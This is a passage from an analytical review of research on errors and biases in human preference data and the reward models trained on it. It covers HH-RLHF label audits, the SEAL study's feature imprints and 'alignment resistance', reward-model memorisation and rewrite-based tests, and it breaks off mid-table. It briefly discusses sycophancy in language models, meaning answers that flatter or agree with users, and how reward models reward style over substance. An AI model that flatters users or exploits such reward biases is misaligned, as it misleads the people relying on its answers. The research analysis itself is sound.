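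The harmlessness data contained many pairs in which both replies were bad. In 39 per cent of them, both replies gave harmful advice, and in another 36 per cent both were wrong or irrelevant. Anthropic's labellers had to choose the better reply even if both explained how to cheat in an exam. Yeh and colleagues recommend letting labellers reject both, so that developers can leave such pairs out of training.

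The audit sorted labels by cause but didn't test whether the mistakes leaned towards longer or more agreeable replies, so it shows that HH-RLHF contains many doubtful labels, but not how many of them contribute to a systematic error.

To clean the dataset, the team reversed every label that all eight reward models disagreed with, and deleted the harmlessness pairs in which only one to three models agreed with the label. They kept the other pairs, including those where the choice is a matter of taste, and published the result as HH-Clean. They then used DPO to train Meta's Llama 3 8B once on the original data and once on the cleaned data, and had GPT-4o compare the two models' answers to 100 prompts. The model trained on HH-Clean won or tied 77 per cent of the time, a higher rate than for models trained on data cleaned by ten other methods. Two of those methods, like that of Wang and colleagues,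 used models trained on HH-RLHF itself to find weak labels. With three other training algorithms, the win-or-tie rate for HH-Clean was between 71 and 73 per cent.

These gains are encouraging, though GPT-4o was the judge and may share preferences with the reward models used for the cleaning. Accuracy in predicting labels also rose from 72 to 83 per cent, but each model was tested on its own test set. Reversing or removing the labels hardest for reward models to predict would automatically produce part of that rise.

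### Confident answers and unnoticed mistakes

Hosking and colleagues found a systematic error in ratings of overall quality. One group of crowdworkers marked errors in news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, while another rated overall quality from 1 to 5. The researchers then estimated how much each kind of error lowered the rating. Refusing a reasonable request lowered it most. Factual errors and misrepresentations of the user's request lowered it much less, so an output can easily contain them and still get a good overall rating.

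The crowdworkers' error marks also varied with their general impression of an output. As an attention check, the researchers sometimes showed an output that a model had written for a different prompt. Crowdworkers rightly marked these outputs as irrelevant, but they also reported more factual errors in them, although being off topic does not make a statement false. Hosking and colleagues suspect that people form an early impression of an answer, which then influences all their other judgements of it.

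For their main test, the researchers gave language models hidden instructions to write either cautiously, as if unfamiliar with the topic, or authoritatively. Other instructions varied the complexity of the language. Because tone might also affect how many real errors a model makes, the researchers checked 300 examples for each type of error themselves. Crowdworkers missed factual errors in general, but missed more in assertive answers and fewer in cautious ones.

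The crowdworkers marked more factual errors in the cautious answers than in the ordinary ones, while the researchers marked fewer. The cautious answers tended to be shorter and so made fewer claims that could be wrong. The researchers left refusals out of this analysis because the instruction to answer cautiously had raised the refusal rate from 3.5 to 24 per cent.

The researchers checked facts themselves to distinguish crowdworkers' mistaken belief in false statements from a preference for confident prose, which could be a matter of taste. This fact-checking is also the study's weak point, because the researchers knew what they were testing and acknowledge that their labels are not strictly unbiased. The crowdworkers also rated outputs on scales, which differs from picking the better one, although they saw two at a time. Still, someone who misses an error when looking for errors is unlikely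 to notice it when only picking the better answer.

Hosking and colleagues found a correlation of 0.68 between assertiveness and overall quality ratings, but couldn't tell from it whether confidence raised the ratings or better answers sounded more confident. They also found that Llama 2 13B Chat, which Meta trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), wrote more assertively than Cohere's Command 52B at the same rated quality. The two models differ in many other ways, so the researchers call this preliminary evidence that RLHF increases assertiveness.

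### Agreement with the user

Sycophancy is harder to find in labels, because agreeing with a user who is right is not an error. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) looked for it in the helpfulness half of HH-RLHF. They described the replies by a list of features, such as whether a reply is truthful and whether it matches the user's beliefs, and fitted a Bayesian logistic regression to predict the chosen reply from them. The regression estimates how much each feature shifts the odds of a reply being chosen, with the other listed features held fixed.

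Replies were somewhat more likely to be chosen if they matched the user's beliefs, biases or preferences, and also if they were truthful. These two tendencies conflict when the user is mistaken. The regression, which used a short list of readable features, predicted 71.3 per cent of choices in data it had not seen. This is about as accurate as a reward model with 52 billion parameters trained on the same dataset (roughly 72 per cent), though the two may be right about different pairs.

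A later re-test, *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026), took into account whether the user's claim was valid. It covered HH-RLHF and two other datasets: Chatbot Arena, where website visitors vote between answers from two language models, and Community Alignment, where people in five countries chose among four answers. Preferred answers were slightly more validating on average. But ties were common, the difference varied in size between datasets, and the largest differences often occurred where agreement was appropriate.

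The labels thus favour agreement somewhat, mainly in certain kinds of conversation. Even a slight bias could matter once a policy has been optimised against it, and Cheng and colleagues, cited in the re-test, found that users can prefer and trust sycophantic advice on personal matters. But the evidence doesn't support the stronger claim that training on human preference data teaches models to flatter in all kinds of conversation.

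### Features nobody chose in advance

Sharma and colleagues could only find effects of features they had listed. In *What's in My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) instead learned the features from the data. They converted each answer into an embedding, a long list of numbers that represents its content, and subtracted one answer's embedding from the other's. They then trained a sparse autoencoder on these differences, a small network that must rebuild its input from a few active features. Theirs had 32 features per dataset, of which about four were active for a typical pair.

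GPT-5 then described what distinguished the two answers in pairs where a feature was strongly active, for example "uses emojis". To test a description, the researchers had a smaller model apply it to 300 other pairs, and they discarded the description if the results didn't correlate with the feature. Finally, they estimated how much each remaining feature changed an answer's predicted chance of winning, holding the difference in length constant.

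The researchers applied the method to seven datasets after removing questions with objectively correct answers. To see how much the features left out, they compared the features' predictions with those of reward models fine-tuned from Llama 3.2 3B. The features had an average AUC of 0.672 and the reward models 0.766, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1. The features therefore captured roughly two-thirds of the reward models' advantage over guessing. For part of the Community Alignment dataset, annotators had written down why they chose an answer. Of these explanations, 60 per cent matched at least one active feature, compared with 33 per cent for features picked at random from the inactive ones.

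Preferences for direct, relevant answers and for structured formatting recurred across datasets. In Community Alignment, writing in paragraphs instead of bullet points lowered an answer's chance of winning by 48 percentage points. Most other preferences were specific to particular datasets, and some reversed between them. In HH-RLHF, complying with a violent or illegal request instead of refusing lowered an answer's chance of winning by 14 points. In Chatbot Arena, refusing lowered it by 31 points, the largest effect in that dataset, although the refusals were often correct responses to toxic requests. Jokes made an answer more likely to win on Reddit and in Chatbot Arena but less likely to win in HH-RLHF. Developers often mix such datasets, so a single reward model may have to fit opposite preferences without information about which group of people it is supposed to represent.

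People within one dataset differ too. Movva and colleagues estimated that 18 per cent of annotators in Community Alignment prefer paragraphs to lists, although the average preference is strongly for lists. This is a real example of the pooling problem from the theory of preference learning.

What a reward model can learn from a dataset also depends on how the dataset's developers produced the answers. If both answers in every pair take the same view of a question, the labels cannot show which view people prefer. PRISM, which contains conversations between about 1,400 people in 38 countries and 21 language models, mostly has pairs that differ in style, tone or willingness to answer. The developers of Community Alignment prompted a single language model for answers that reflect diverse values, so its pairs differ more in substance.

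Movva and colleagues point out that the effects are correlations. The feature list also depends on the method. A second team, which used a different embedding model and tried several alternatives, found the published features hard to replicate and got many near-duplicates. Findings that someone has checked by reading the pairs, such as the votes against refusals, are therefore more reliable than the exact list.

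### Training with and without a given pair

That second team wanted to know what a reward model takes from its training data. Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, measured this by counterfactual memorisation, which compares reward models that saw a preference pair in training with reward models that did not. For each of two datasets, they trained 25 reward models on different subsets, arranged so that every pair appeared in 20 subsets and was missing from five. They then calculated

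memorisation = average P(chosen over rejected) when the pair was in training − the same average when it was not,

where P is the probability the Bradley-Terry formula gives to the recorded choice. If models that saw a pair give the chosen answer a probability of 0.95 and models that didn't see it give 0.40, the memorisation score is 0.55. A pair that both groups predict equally well scores zero, because the models could infer the choice from other examples.

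The researchers used PRISM, which has about 58,000 pairs, and an English-language part of Community Alignment, which has 137,000. They held out all of a person's pairs together, so that a model could not learn someone's tastes from one conversation and apply them in another.

To see which pairs the models memorised, they described every answer by 84 features, including length, emotional tone, politeness and refusal, and added the datasets' information about users and conversations. They then trained a small neural network to predict the models' performance on each pair from the differences between the two answers. In PRISM, the network explained 56 per cent of the variance in performance on seen pairs, 52 per cent on unseen pairs and 39 per cent of the variance in memorisation. The corresponding figures for Community Alignment were 63, 38 and 33 per cent. They then used SHAP, a standard attribution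 method, to divide each prediction among the features.

PRISM users scored each answer from 1 to 100, so the gap between two scores shows how strongly a user preferred one answer. The reward models' performance on pairs they had seen in training improved a great deal as this gap grew, but their performance on unseen pairs barely changed except at the extremes. Verhoeven and colleagues call this a misallocation because they think a reward model should handle obvious cases by general rules and save memorisation for close or controversial ones.

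That ideal is questionable. If people are nearly evenly split on a pair, its label is close to random, and memorising it would only store noise. The PRISM result also follows partly from the training method, because the loss took the user's margin as an input. The same pattern appeared in Community Alignment, where the loss did not use a margin, but the researchers had to estimate margins in that dataset from cases where several users had seen the same prompt.

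In PRISM, which language model wrote the answer had an even stronger influence. The reward models were never given this information but could infer it from style, and their average scores ranked the 21 language models in nearly the same order as users' ratings did. When an answer from a generally popular model lost, reward models trained on the pair did moderately worse than usual, and those not trained on it did much worse. Recognising answers from popular models is a reasonable way to predict votes in PRISM, but it helps little in RLHF, where every answer comes from the same policy. The reward models did worse on pairs in which both answers came from one model.

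In the Community Alignment dataset, reward models were unusually poor at predicting unseen choices by people with at most a secondary education. Verhoeven and colleagues found no difference between these users and others in English proficiency or choice of topics. Unlike other users, however, nearly all of them had joined in a second recruitment wave, which aimed to include more people with less education. The researchers conclude that the reward models memorised an artefact of how the dataset was assembled. This is plausible, but the first wave included too few such users to reliably separate the effect of recruitment from that of education.

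Length and compliance showed the opposite pattern to the user's margin, influencing the models' predictions more on unseen pairs than on seen ones. Verhoeven and colleagues read this as overgeneralisation. On unseen pairs, the reward models tended to favour longer, more complex answers and answers that complied with the request. They were reliable on pairs won by a short answer or a refusal only if those pairs had been in their training data. In PRISM, many of the most memorised pairs had a very short winning answer, sometimes a single word.

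Sycophancy had little influence overall. When only the chosen answer accepted the user's framing without question, reward models did markedly worse on unseen pairs, so they had not learned a general rule to prefer such answers.

These results come from small models. The researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B with adapters, which leave the original network fixed and train a small set of added parameters, about 2 per cent of the total. Earlier work suggests that models memorise less with adapter training than with full fine-tuning. But the researchers trained for three passes through the data, although accuracy on unseen pairs peaked after one, and this probably exaggerated memorisation. After three passes, accuracy was 63 per cent on PRISM and 69 per cent on Community Alignment. In a check with a 3-billion-parameter model and fewer training runs, the researchers found nearly the same ranking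 of the groups of features. They draw no conclusions about models above 10 billion parameters. Individual memorisation scores are noisy because the researchers had only five models per pair to measure unseen performance.

### Copied errors and added errors

A reward model can copy its labellers' errors or infer a false rule from sound labels. The votes against refusals in Chatbot Arena allow a direct test for copying, because researchers can change only those labels. Movva and colleagues trained a reward model on the original votes and measured its accuracy on the safety questions in RewardBench 2. It scored 8.9 per cent, far below the 25 per cent expected from guessing. They then reversed the labels of the 1,000 pairs in which the refusal feature was strongest and retrained the model. Its safety score rose to 46.2 per cent, with no significant loss on other kinds of question. Since only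 the labels had changed, the original votes must have caused much of the failure.

The HH-Clean experiment also changed labels and retrained. It reversed some labels and deleted others, for several reasons at once, and measured the general quality of a model's answers. It shows that label quality matters but does not trace any particular error to its source.

In Community Alignment, answers that emphasise environmental sustainability are 34 points less likely to win. Three-quarters of the annotators place themselves in the political centre or on the left, so hostility to the subject is an unlikely explanation. When Movva and colleagues read the pairs, they found that sustainability was usually irrelevant to what the user had asked. The annotators were right to reject those answers, but a reward model might learn to mark down sustainability even when someone asks about it. Movva and colleagues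 raise this risk but did not test for it. A regression on the labels could not detect the error, which would appear only in a trained reward model's scores.

Verhoeven and colleagues examined trained models, but they judged them against the recorded labels. Suppose a one-word answer was labelled better than a detailed one, and reward models that hadn't seen the pair scored the detailed answer higher. The user may have wanted one word, in which case the models relied too heavily on length. Or the user may have clicked the wrong answer, in which case the models were right and those that had seen the pair memorised a mistake. The memorisation score is equally high either way. Overuse of length is the likelier explanation for a pattern that appears in two datasets, but to find out how much of the pattern it explains, people would have to re-judge the pairs in which the shorter answer won, as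 Yeh and colleagues' annotators did for pairs where no reward model's scores matched the label.

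## The SEAL study: regressing reward scores on labelled features

Movva and colleagues looked for features that predict which answer people choose. A similar regression can estimate which features raise a trained reward model's scores, using those scores in place of people's choices. In *SEAL*, Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2024) ran this kind of regression on two reward models, only one of which had been trained on Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset. The team, from Harvard and OpenAI, wanted to know what a reward model learns from human preferences, which preferences it fails to learn, and whether small changes in wording change its scores.

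### The reward models and the labels

Both reward models are fine-tuned versions of DeBERTa-v3-large, a 435-million-parameter language model, and are much smaller than InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model. The earlier one, OpenAssistant's *reward-model-deberta-v3-large* (2023), was trained on comparisons of answers to questions, summaries, and synthetic replies to instructions. The later one, OpenAssistant's *reward-model-deberta-v3-large-v2*, was trained on the same three datasets plus Anthropic's HH-RLHF. If OpenAssistant changed nothing else, differences between the two models' scores show the effect of adding HH-RLHF.

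Revel and colleagues scored 160,800 pairs from HH-RLHF with both models. Each pair is two copies of a conversation with different final replies. The team had GPT-4 Turbo read all 321,600 conversations and fill in a 19-item form for each. Most items were yes-or-no questions about the last reply, such as whether it was helpful, harmless, honest, eloquent or a refusal. The team kept to simple questions because the language model had been inconsistent in trials when rating on a scale from 1 to 3. Sentiment was an exception, with the options negative, neutral and positive.

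Helpfulness and harmlessness were the target features, which the designers wanted to reward. The team called the other 17 "spoiler" features, meaning spurious ones. That name suits eloquence and a positive tone, but the 17 also include honesty, insults and breaches of privacy, which most designers would want a reward model to take into account. *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (2026) points out that statistics alone cannot show that a feature is spurious. Someone has to judge whether the feature correlates with the label because of quality or for some other reason.

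### Feature imprint

The study's first measure, feature imprint, is the number of points that a feature adds to the reward when the other labelled features stay the same. The regression behind it is

reward of a conversation = baseline of its pair + sum of the imprints of the features it has + error.

The baseline absorbs whatever the two conversations in a pair share, including the topic. Subtracting one conversation's equation from the other's removes it, so each imprint depends only on pairs in which GPT-4 Turbo gave the two conversations different labels for that feature. The regression table covers 15 of the 19 items, and these are the main results:

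| Feature | Imprint before HH-RLHF | Imprint after HH-RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless | −0.85 | 2.09 |
| Helpful | 0.79 | 1.08 |
| Eloquent | 1.40 | 0.81 |
| Sentiment, per step towards positive | 0.59 | 0.77 |
| Refusal | −0.12 | 0.61 |
| Breaks privacy | 0.50 | −1.10 |
| Sexually explicit | 0.20 | −0.62 |
| Presents itself as human or conscious | −0.92 | −0.61 |
| Coherent | 0.23 | −0.38 |
| Honest | −0.26 | −0.17 |
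| Good vocabulary in the user's messages | 0.26 | 0.21 |

The scores of both models span 14 to 15 points from lowest to highest, so the two columns are roughly comparable.

Suppose a user asks for something dangerous, and one reply gives harmful help while the other is a harmless but unhelpful refusal. Based on the sum of the imprints, the later model would score the refusal 2.09 + 0.61 − 1.08 = 1.62 points higher than the harmful reply, while the earlier model would score it 1.75 points lower. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the predicted chance that a person chooses the refusal rises from about 15 per cent with the earlier model to more than 80 per cent with the later one. The later model appears to have learned much of what Anthropic's harmlessness labels were meant to teach.

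Style is still strongly associated with the later model's scores. Eloquence adds three-quarters as many points as helpfulness, and a change from negative to positive sentiment adds 1.53 points, more than helpfulness does. If these numbers measure real effects, an unhelpful reply can outscore a helpful one by being better written and more cheerful.

Some of the smaller coefficients are hard to interpret literally. GPT-4 Turbo marked 87 per cent of chosen replies and 80 per cent of rejected ones as coherent, yet coherence has a negative imprint in the model trained on those choices. The model probably doesn't reward incoherence. Coherence overlaps with helpfulness and eloquence, and a regression can give one of several overlapping features the wrong sign when it divides the credit among them. The team removed a feature only if the others explained more than 80 per cent of its variance, so the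 remaining features could still overlap a great deal.

The item about the user's vocabulary provides an accidental check on the labels. Both conversations in a pair contain the same user messages, so GPT-4 Turbo should have given them the same label, leaving no differences from which to estimate an imprint. The regression nevertheless gives 0.21 for the later model, nine times its standard error. GPT-4 Turbo must sometimes have labelled the same messages differently, and more favourably when they came with a higher-scoring reply. It read each conversation as a whole, so a good reply may have raised its rating of the user's writing, much as Hosking and colleagues' crowdworkers found extra factual errors in replies that were merely off topic. The imprints of honesty, manipulation and discrimination, all between −0.17 and −0.21, are statistically significant but no larger in magnitude than this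 artefact.

Revel and colleagues also measured how far training on HH-RLHF had shifted each pair's scores. They treated the two scores as a vector and took the angle between the vectors from before and after training. They concluded from a regression on these angles that harmlessness affects the reward model through both chosen and rejected replies, and helpfulness only through rejected ones.

The angle depends on where zero lies, but Bradley-Terry rewards have no natural zero. Suppose the earlier model scores the chosen reply −1 and the rejected one −2, and the later model scores them −2 and −1. The angle is 37 degrees. Adding 10 to all four scores changes no preference but shrinks the angle to 7 degrees. The conclusion about helpfulness may therefore reflect the two models' zero points as much as what training changed.

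### Alignment resistance

The second measure, alignment resistance, is the share of pairs in which the reward model scores the rejected reply higher, or 1 minus pairwise accuracy. It is 43 per cent for the earlier model and 26 per cent for the later one. Revel and colleagues sorted the pairs into four regimes by whether each model agreed with the human label, and also reported how often GPT-4 Turbo agreed with it.

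| Regime | Earlier model agrees with label | Later model agrees with label | Share of pairs | GPT-4 Turbo's agreement with label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Became aligned | No | Yes | 0.26 | 0.74 |
| Stayed aligned | Yes | Yes | 0.48 | 0.86 |
| Stayed misaligned | No | No | 0.18 | 0.34 |
| Reversed | Yes | No | 0.08 | 0.47 |

The later model matches the label on about three-fifths of the pairs that the earlier model got wrong, but fails to match it on one in seven of the pairs that the earlier model got right.

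Revel and colleagues inferred GPT-4 Turbo's preference from the form, because it never compared the two replies directly. A reply marked helpful beats one marked unhelpful, and if the two match on helpfulness, one marked harmless beats one marked harmful. If they match on both, GPT-4 Turbo counts as indifferent, which happened in 73 per cent of pairs. The agreement rates must exclude those pairs, because GPT-4 Turbo's agreement on 86 per cent of the pairs that stayed aligned would otherwise amount to 41 per cent of the dataset, more than the 27 per cent on which it expressed a preference.

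The last column is the study's best evidence that some of the resistance comes from bad labels. If every human label were right, and GPT-4 Turbo's mistakes were unrelated to those of the reward models, GPT-4 Turbo should agree with the labels about equally often in all four regimes. Instead, agreement drops to 34 per cent where both reward models scored the rejected reply higher. Either many of the labels are mistaken, or the language models make the same errors. Revel and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 Turbo and the reward model judge helpfulness and harmlessness by similar standards, which sometimes differ from the labellers'. Mistaken labels are the likelier explanation for many of these cases, because the annotators who re-judged pairs for HH-Clean also mostly agreed with the reward models.

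Bad labels could probably explain only a small part of the 26 per cent. If the pairs on which GPT-4 Turbo chose one response are spread evenly over the regimes, its choice matched the later reward model's rather than the human label in only about one in six of the pairs that the reward model got wrong. In most of the others, GPT-4 Turbo favoured neither response.

Revel and colleagues take this indifference as a sign that many replies are hard to tell apart, so the human choice would be close to random. The reward model's two scores are often nearly equal, and the team also came to this view by reading pairs. In one pair, a user asks whether it is legal to put bullet holes in a Chinese flag. One reply begins with "Sure", then advises the user to find another way to express himself, while the other tells him to stop asking questions about the United States government. It's hard to say what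 a reward model should learn from a preference for either reply.

But a form with two yes-or-no questions will produce many ties even when the replies differ greatly. GPT-4 Turbo marked 78 per cent of chosen replies and 70 per cent of rejected ones as helpful, and about nine in ten of both as harmless. Two helpful, harmless replies count as equal even if one is far better. So 73 per cent is an upper limit on the share of pairs GPT-4 Turbo would have found equally good, and a direct comparison might have given a much lower figure.

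The rule for deriving GPT-4 Turbo's preference also counts some correct labels as errors. When helpfulness and harmlessness conflict, the rule puts helpfulness first, so it ranks a helpful but harmful reply above a harmless refusal. (One sentence in the paper describes the opposite, but the full list of cases in the appendix puts helpfulness first.) In the harmlessness half of HH-RLHF, however, the chosen reply is the less harmful one, so a label there that correctly favours a refusal would count as a disagreement with GPT-4 Turbo. This could explain why agreement is lower for pairs that became aligned than for pairs that stayed aligned, since the later model gives refusals a higher score and the earlier one did not.

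A further regression relates resistance to the features of both replies. The later model was more likely to contradict the human label when the rejected reply was eloquent, harmless, positive or a refusal, and when the chosen reply contained insults or sexual content. Revel and colleagues describe these as rejected replies that are too "good" and chosen replies that are too "bad". The model may be correcting the label when it gives a high score to a harmless reply that the labeller rejected, but giving style too much weight when it does the same for an eloquent one.

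The size of these associations is uncertain because the published standard errors do not fit the method described. The paper describes a logistic regression, in which coefficients are changes in log-odds. With N pairs, the standard error for a yes-or-no feature normally can't be smaller than 4/√N, which is 0.01 for 160,800 pairs. Several of the published standard errors are about 0.003, which is what an ordinary linear regression would give. If the paper used one, its coefficients are changes in probability, and the coefficient of 0.117 for an eloquent rejected reply would mean that resistance is 12 percentage points more likely, a larger effect than 0.117 in log-odds.

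### Checking the resistance figures

The abstract gives the 26 per cent as the rate "in portions of the dataset where LM-labelers disagreed with human preferences". But the body calculates it over all pairs, as the table of regimes confirms, because 0.18 and 0.08 add up to 0.26. The rate among disputed pairs must be higher. If the pairs on which GPT-4 Turbo had a preference are again spread evenly, the later model contradicts the human label in about 54 per cent of the cases where GPT-4 Turbo does. The version that Revel and colleagues published at the AAAI conference in 2025 contains the same mismatch between abstract and body.

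The later model had also trained on these pairs, so its 26 per cent resistance measures how much of its training data it failed to fit. It should do worse on pairs it had not seen. OpenAssistant reports 69.25 per cent accuracy on validation pairs from Anthropic's data, which corresponds to resistance of 31 per cent. The earlier model had seen none of Anthropic's pairs, and OpenAssistant's accuracy figure for it, 55.62 per cent, is close to the 57 per cent in SEAL. Accuracy therefore rose by about 14 points on new pairs, compared with 17 in SEAL. The other 3 points may reflect memorisation of the kind that Verhoeven and colleagues measured, which may also account for some of the pairs in the table that "became aligned".

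Near the end of the paper, Revel and colleagues report resistance of 49 per cent for WebGPT (answers to questions) and 66 per cent for summaries, two of the other training datasets. The second figure would mean that the reward model ranked only 34 per cent of summary pairs correctly, although it had trained on this task and guessing would get 50 per cent right. OpenAssistant's results for the same datasets are very different.

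| Dataset | Resistance in SEAL | Resistance implied by OpenAssistant, earlier model | Resistance implied by OpenAssistant, later model |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 49% | 39% | 38% |
| Summaries | 66% | 28% | 29% |

A footnote refers readers to OpenAssistant's figures and attributes a "small discrepancy" to the way its developers split text into tokens. That explanation is unconvincing for a gap of 37 or 38 percentage points. The team may have read the summary labels the wrong way round, in which case the true accuracy would be 66 per cent, much closer to OpenAssistant's 71 or 72. Nothing in the paper confirms this, and it would not explain the WebGPT figure, so neither reported accuracy is safe to cite. Any error here doesn't affect the main analysis, which uses only HH-RLHF.

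### The rewriting test

The third measure, robustness, comes from changing the existing replies and scoring them again. Revel and colleagues took a random 1 per cent of the pairs, about 1,600, and told Mistral 7B, a small language model, to rewrite them by altering only vocabulary and grammar and keeping the meaning, including anything toxic. A text-similarity model scored most rewritten conversations close to the maximum of 1. The team then labelled the new versions for helpfulness, harmlessness, coherence, eloquence and sentiment, and analysed those whose helpfulness and harmlessness labels had not changed.

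The later reward model's agreement with the human labels fell from 0.74 to 0.71. To find out which changes were responsible, the team ran a regression on whether a pair had gone from agreement to disagreement. Two of the 12 kinds of change they tested had a significant effect. Disagreement became more likely when the chosen reply became less positive and when the rejected reply became more positive. Both effects would remain significant after a standard correction for 12 tests, and both would be expected if a positive tone raises the reward.

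Revel and colleagues convert the coefficients, 0.117 and 0.098, into odds ratios of 1.13 and 1.12, although the second should be 1.10. They also attribute the second effect to the chosen reply, but the coefficient is for the rejected one. The standard errors are again too small for a logistic regression, so these coefficients may also be changes in probability, which would make the effect considerably larger than the paper's odds ratios suggest. Suppose 10 per cent of pairs go from agreement to disagreement when the tone stays the same. Multiplying the odds by 1.13 would raise this to about 11 per cent, whereas adding 0.117 to the probability would raise it to about 22 per cent.

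For eloquence, however, the coefficient was −0.013, indistinguishable from zero. Rejected replies that became more eloquent should have caused about as many new disagreements as those that became more positive, because the imprint of eloquence, 0.81, is slightly larger than the 0.77 for one step of sentiment. Perhaps the reward model responds to something that usually accompanies eloquence in HH-RLHF, such as detail, and Mistral 7B did not add it. Or GPT-4 Turbo may judge eloquence too inconsistently for an effect to show in a sample of this size.

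The test is closer to an experiment than the other two measures, but Revel and colleagues didn't ask Mistral 7B for more cheerful or gloomier versions, so tone changed only where it happened to, possibly together with length or emphasis. The regression also counts only the pairs that the reward model stopped ranking correctly after rewriting. It leaves out the pairs that the reward model began to rank correctly, so it cannot show whether changes in tone corrected as many rankings as they spoiled.

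### What the coefficients cannot separate

A regression holds constant only the features that researchers have measured, and the SEAL form has no item for length. Suppose that eloquent replies in HH-RLHF are on average 50 words longer than plain ones, and that the reward model adds 0.01 points per word. Length would then account for 0.5 of the 0.81 points that the regression attributes to eloquence, and penalising eloquence would mostly correct the wrong thing. The researchers acknowledge that they had no systematic way of finding spoiler features. They drew up their list by reading the data and by trial and error.

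Adding length to the list would only partly solve the problem. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) allows features such as length, politeness and hedging to be correlated, but requires that they remain distinguishable on the audit distribution, the fixed set of prompts and answers a researcher uses to examine the reward model. If every polite answer in that set were long, no regression could separate the effects of politeness and length. The paper also notes that length can reflect several mechanisms at once. A longer answer may contain both more useful detail and more padding, and a single coefficient for length combines their effects.

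*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) lists assumptions under which a regression on the differences between two answers can separate real causes of quality from spurious features. Every feature must be either present or absent. The true reward must depend only on the real causes and their pairwise combinations, and only a few of these terms must have an effect. Spurious features must not be consequences of real causes. SEAL's features probably violate the last assumption. A language model may write more fluently because it can answer the question correctly, which would make eloquence partly a result of what makes the reply helpful.

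The results also depend on the accuracy of the labels. To check them, Revel and colleagues had two small open models, Gemma 7B and Mistral 7B, label 1 per cent of the data. Their labels largely matched GPT-4 Turbo's on harmlessness and coherence, and somewhat less on helpfulness. Some of the labels for sentiment and eloquence had no correlation. GPT-4 Turbo is the stronger model and may have been right, but the study's case for spurious rewards depends mainly on these two stylistic features, and no human checked their labels. The researchers warn of circularity when one language model supplies the labels for judging another.

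Later audits handle these problems differently. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026), which also uses HH-RLHF, measures bias by the simple correlation between each feature and the reward. This is easier to calculate than an imprint but is weaker evidence, because it holds no other feature constant. *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* adds checks before any feature enters the analysis. One removes criteria that give nearly every answer the same score. By that test, SEAL should have dropped its item on the user's vocabulary, since GPT-4 Turbo gave the favourable answer for 98.5 per cent of conversations. Another check calculates the share of each criterion's variation that length and formatting explain, a figure SEAL does not give for eloquence.

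Other researchers have replaced the hand-written list with features taken from inside the reward model. The model's score is a weighted sum of the numbers in its last internal state. *IR³* (2026) uses a sparse autoencoder to express that state as a sum of a few learned features. The score then splits into one contribution per feature. The size of each contribution follows from the model's weights and doesn't depend on which other features researchers chose to measure. When *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) manipulated one such feature, which tended to be active in safe replies, scores rose for safety-related data and hardly changed for other data. This is direct evidence that the feature affects the score, which SEAL's regression cannot provide. But researchers must still work out what each feature represents by reading the answers that activate it most, and a feature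 that seems to represent eloquence might again turn out to represent length.

### From imprint to fine-tuned model

Revel and colleagues did not train a policy, so any effect of these imprints on a language model is an inference. According to the formula for the optimal policy, a bonus of 0.81 would more than double the odds of an eloquent answer over an equally good plain one if β = 1, and multiply them by 57 if β = 0.2. This calculation assumes that eloquence itself causes the higher score, and that the bonus stays the same for the answers a policy writes during training. Revel and colleagues tested neither assumption. Testing the first requires answers that differ in only one feature, which researchers used in 2026 to study a DeBERTa reward model from the same family.

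## Controlled tests with matched answers

A matched-pair test checks whether a feature of an answer, such as its length or eloquence, itself raises the reward. Researchers change that feature, keep the content the same, and score both versions with the same reward model. The average difference between the two scores is the effect of that feature.

This design supports a causal conclusion because a reward model's score depends only on the text it receives. If two texts differ only in length, length must explain any difference in their scores. Unmeasured features can bias a regression, but here they cancel out because they are identical in both versions.

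However, the conclusion is reliable only if the edit changes nothing except the feature being tested. Adding a fixed phrase to the start of an answer meets this condition. Making an answer more eloquent or more cheerful requires rewriting it, and the language models that researchers use for this often change other things as well.

### Rewriting an answer twice

Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) demonstrated the problem in *RATE* using film reviews from IMDb. They added typing errors only to reviews that began with a vowel. A reward model should penalize the errors but ignore the first letter of a review. They then had GPT-4o rewrite each review so that those beginning with a vowel began with a consonant, and vice versa.

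One misspelled review began "It wsa great to see" and scored −7.6. GPT-4o's version began "Great to see" and scored −5.6, because GPT-4o had also corrected the spelling without being asked. Comparing these two scores would suggest that starting with a vowel lowers the score by 2 points. Reber and colleagues therefore had GPT-4o rewrite its own version to start with a vowel again. This second rewrite began "It was great to see" and also scored −5.6. Both rewrites had clean spelling, so comparing them correctly showed that the opening vowel made no difference to the score.

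Their method, the Rewrite-based Attribute Treatment Estimator (RATE), does this for every answer in a dataset:

effect of a feature = average of (reward of the rewrite with the feature − reward of the rewrite without it).

The calculation doesn't use the original answer's score. As the researchers misspelled more of the words, the estimate from single rewrites became increasingly negative, as did the estimate from comparing the average scores of reviews that did and didn't start with a vowel. RATE's estimate stayed near zero.

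Reber and colleagues prove that RATE gives the correct effect if the unintended changes don't depend on the direction of the rewrite and add to the reward separately from the feature under study. Spelling corrections meet the first assumption, because GPT-4o makes them in both directions. Rewriting for length probably violates it, because lengthening an answer tends to add information and shortening it tends to remove some, so the two versions still differ in information after a second rewrite. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with an answer about the benefits of exercise. The short version mentions stronger muscles and less stress. The long version adds jogging or cycling for at least 30 minutes a day and a reduction in cortisol, so it is also more specific and more technical.

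When Reber and colleagues applied RATE to several leading reward models, they found much smaller effects of length, complexity and helpfulness than they got by comparing group averages, but a larger effect of sentiment. They suggest that the length bias other researchers have reported may come mainly from comparing answers that also differ in other ways.

### Length, with correctness held fixed

Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five reward models on questions with known answers, so they could use factual correctness as the standard. One, which they call DeBERTa, is the later of the two OpenAssistant models in SEAL. The other four are newer: three from Skywork and one from the Allen Institute for AI (AllenAI). The newer models score between 70 and 89 per cent on RewardBench 2, while DeBERTa scores 26 per cent, barely better than guessing.

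| Reward model | Scores a correct solution above a wrong one | Same, with the correct solution padded | Accuracy lost when the correct answer is hedged | Sides with the user's wrong answer |
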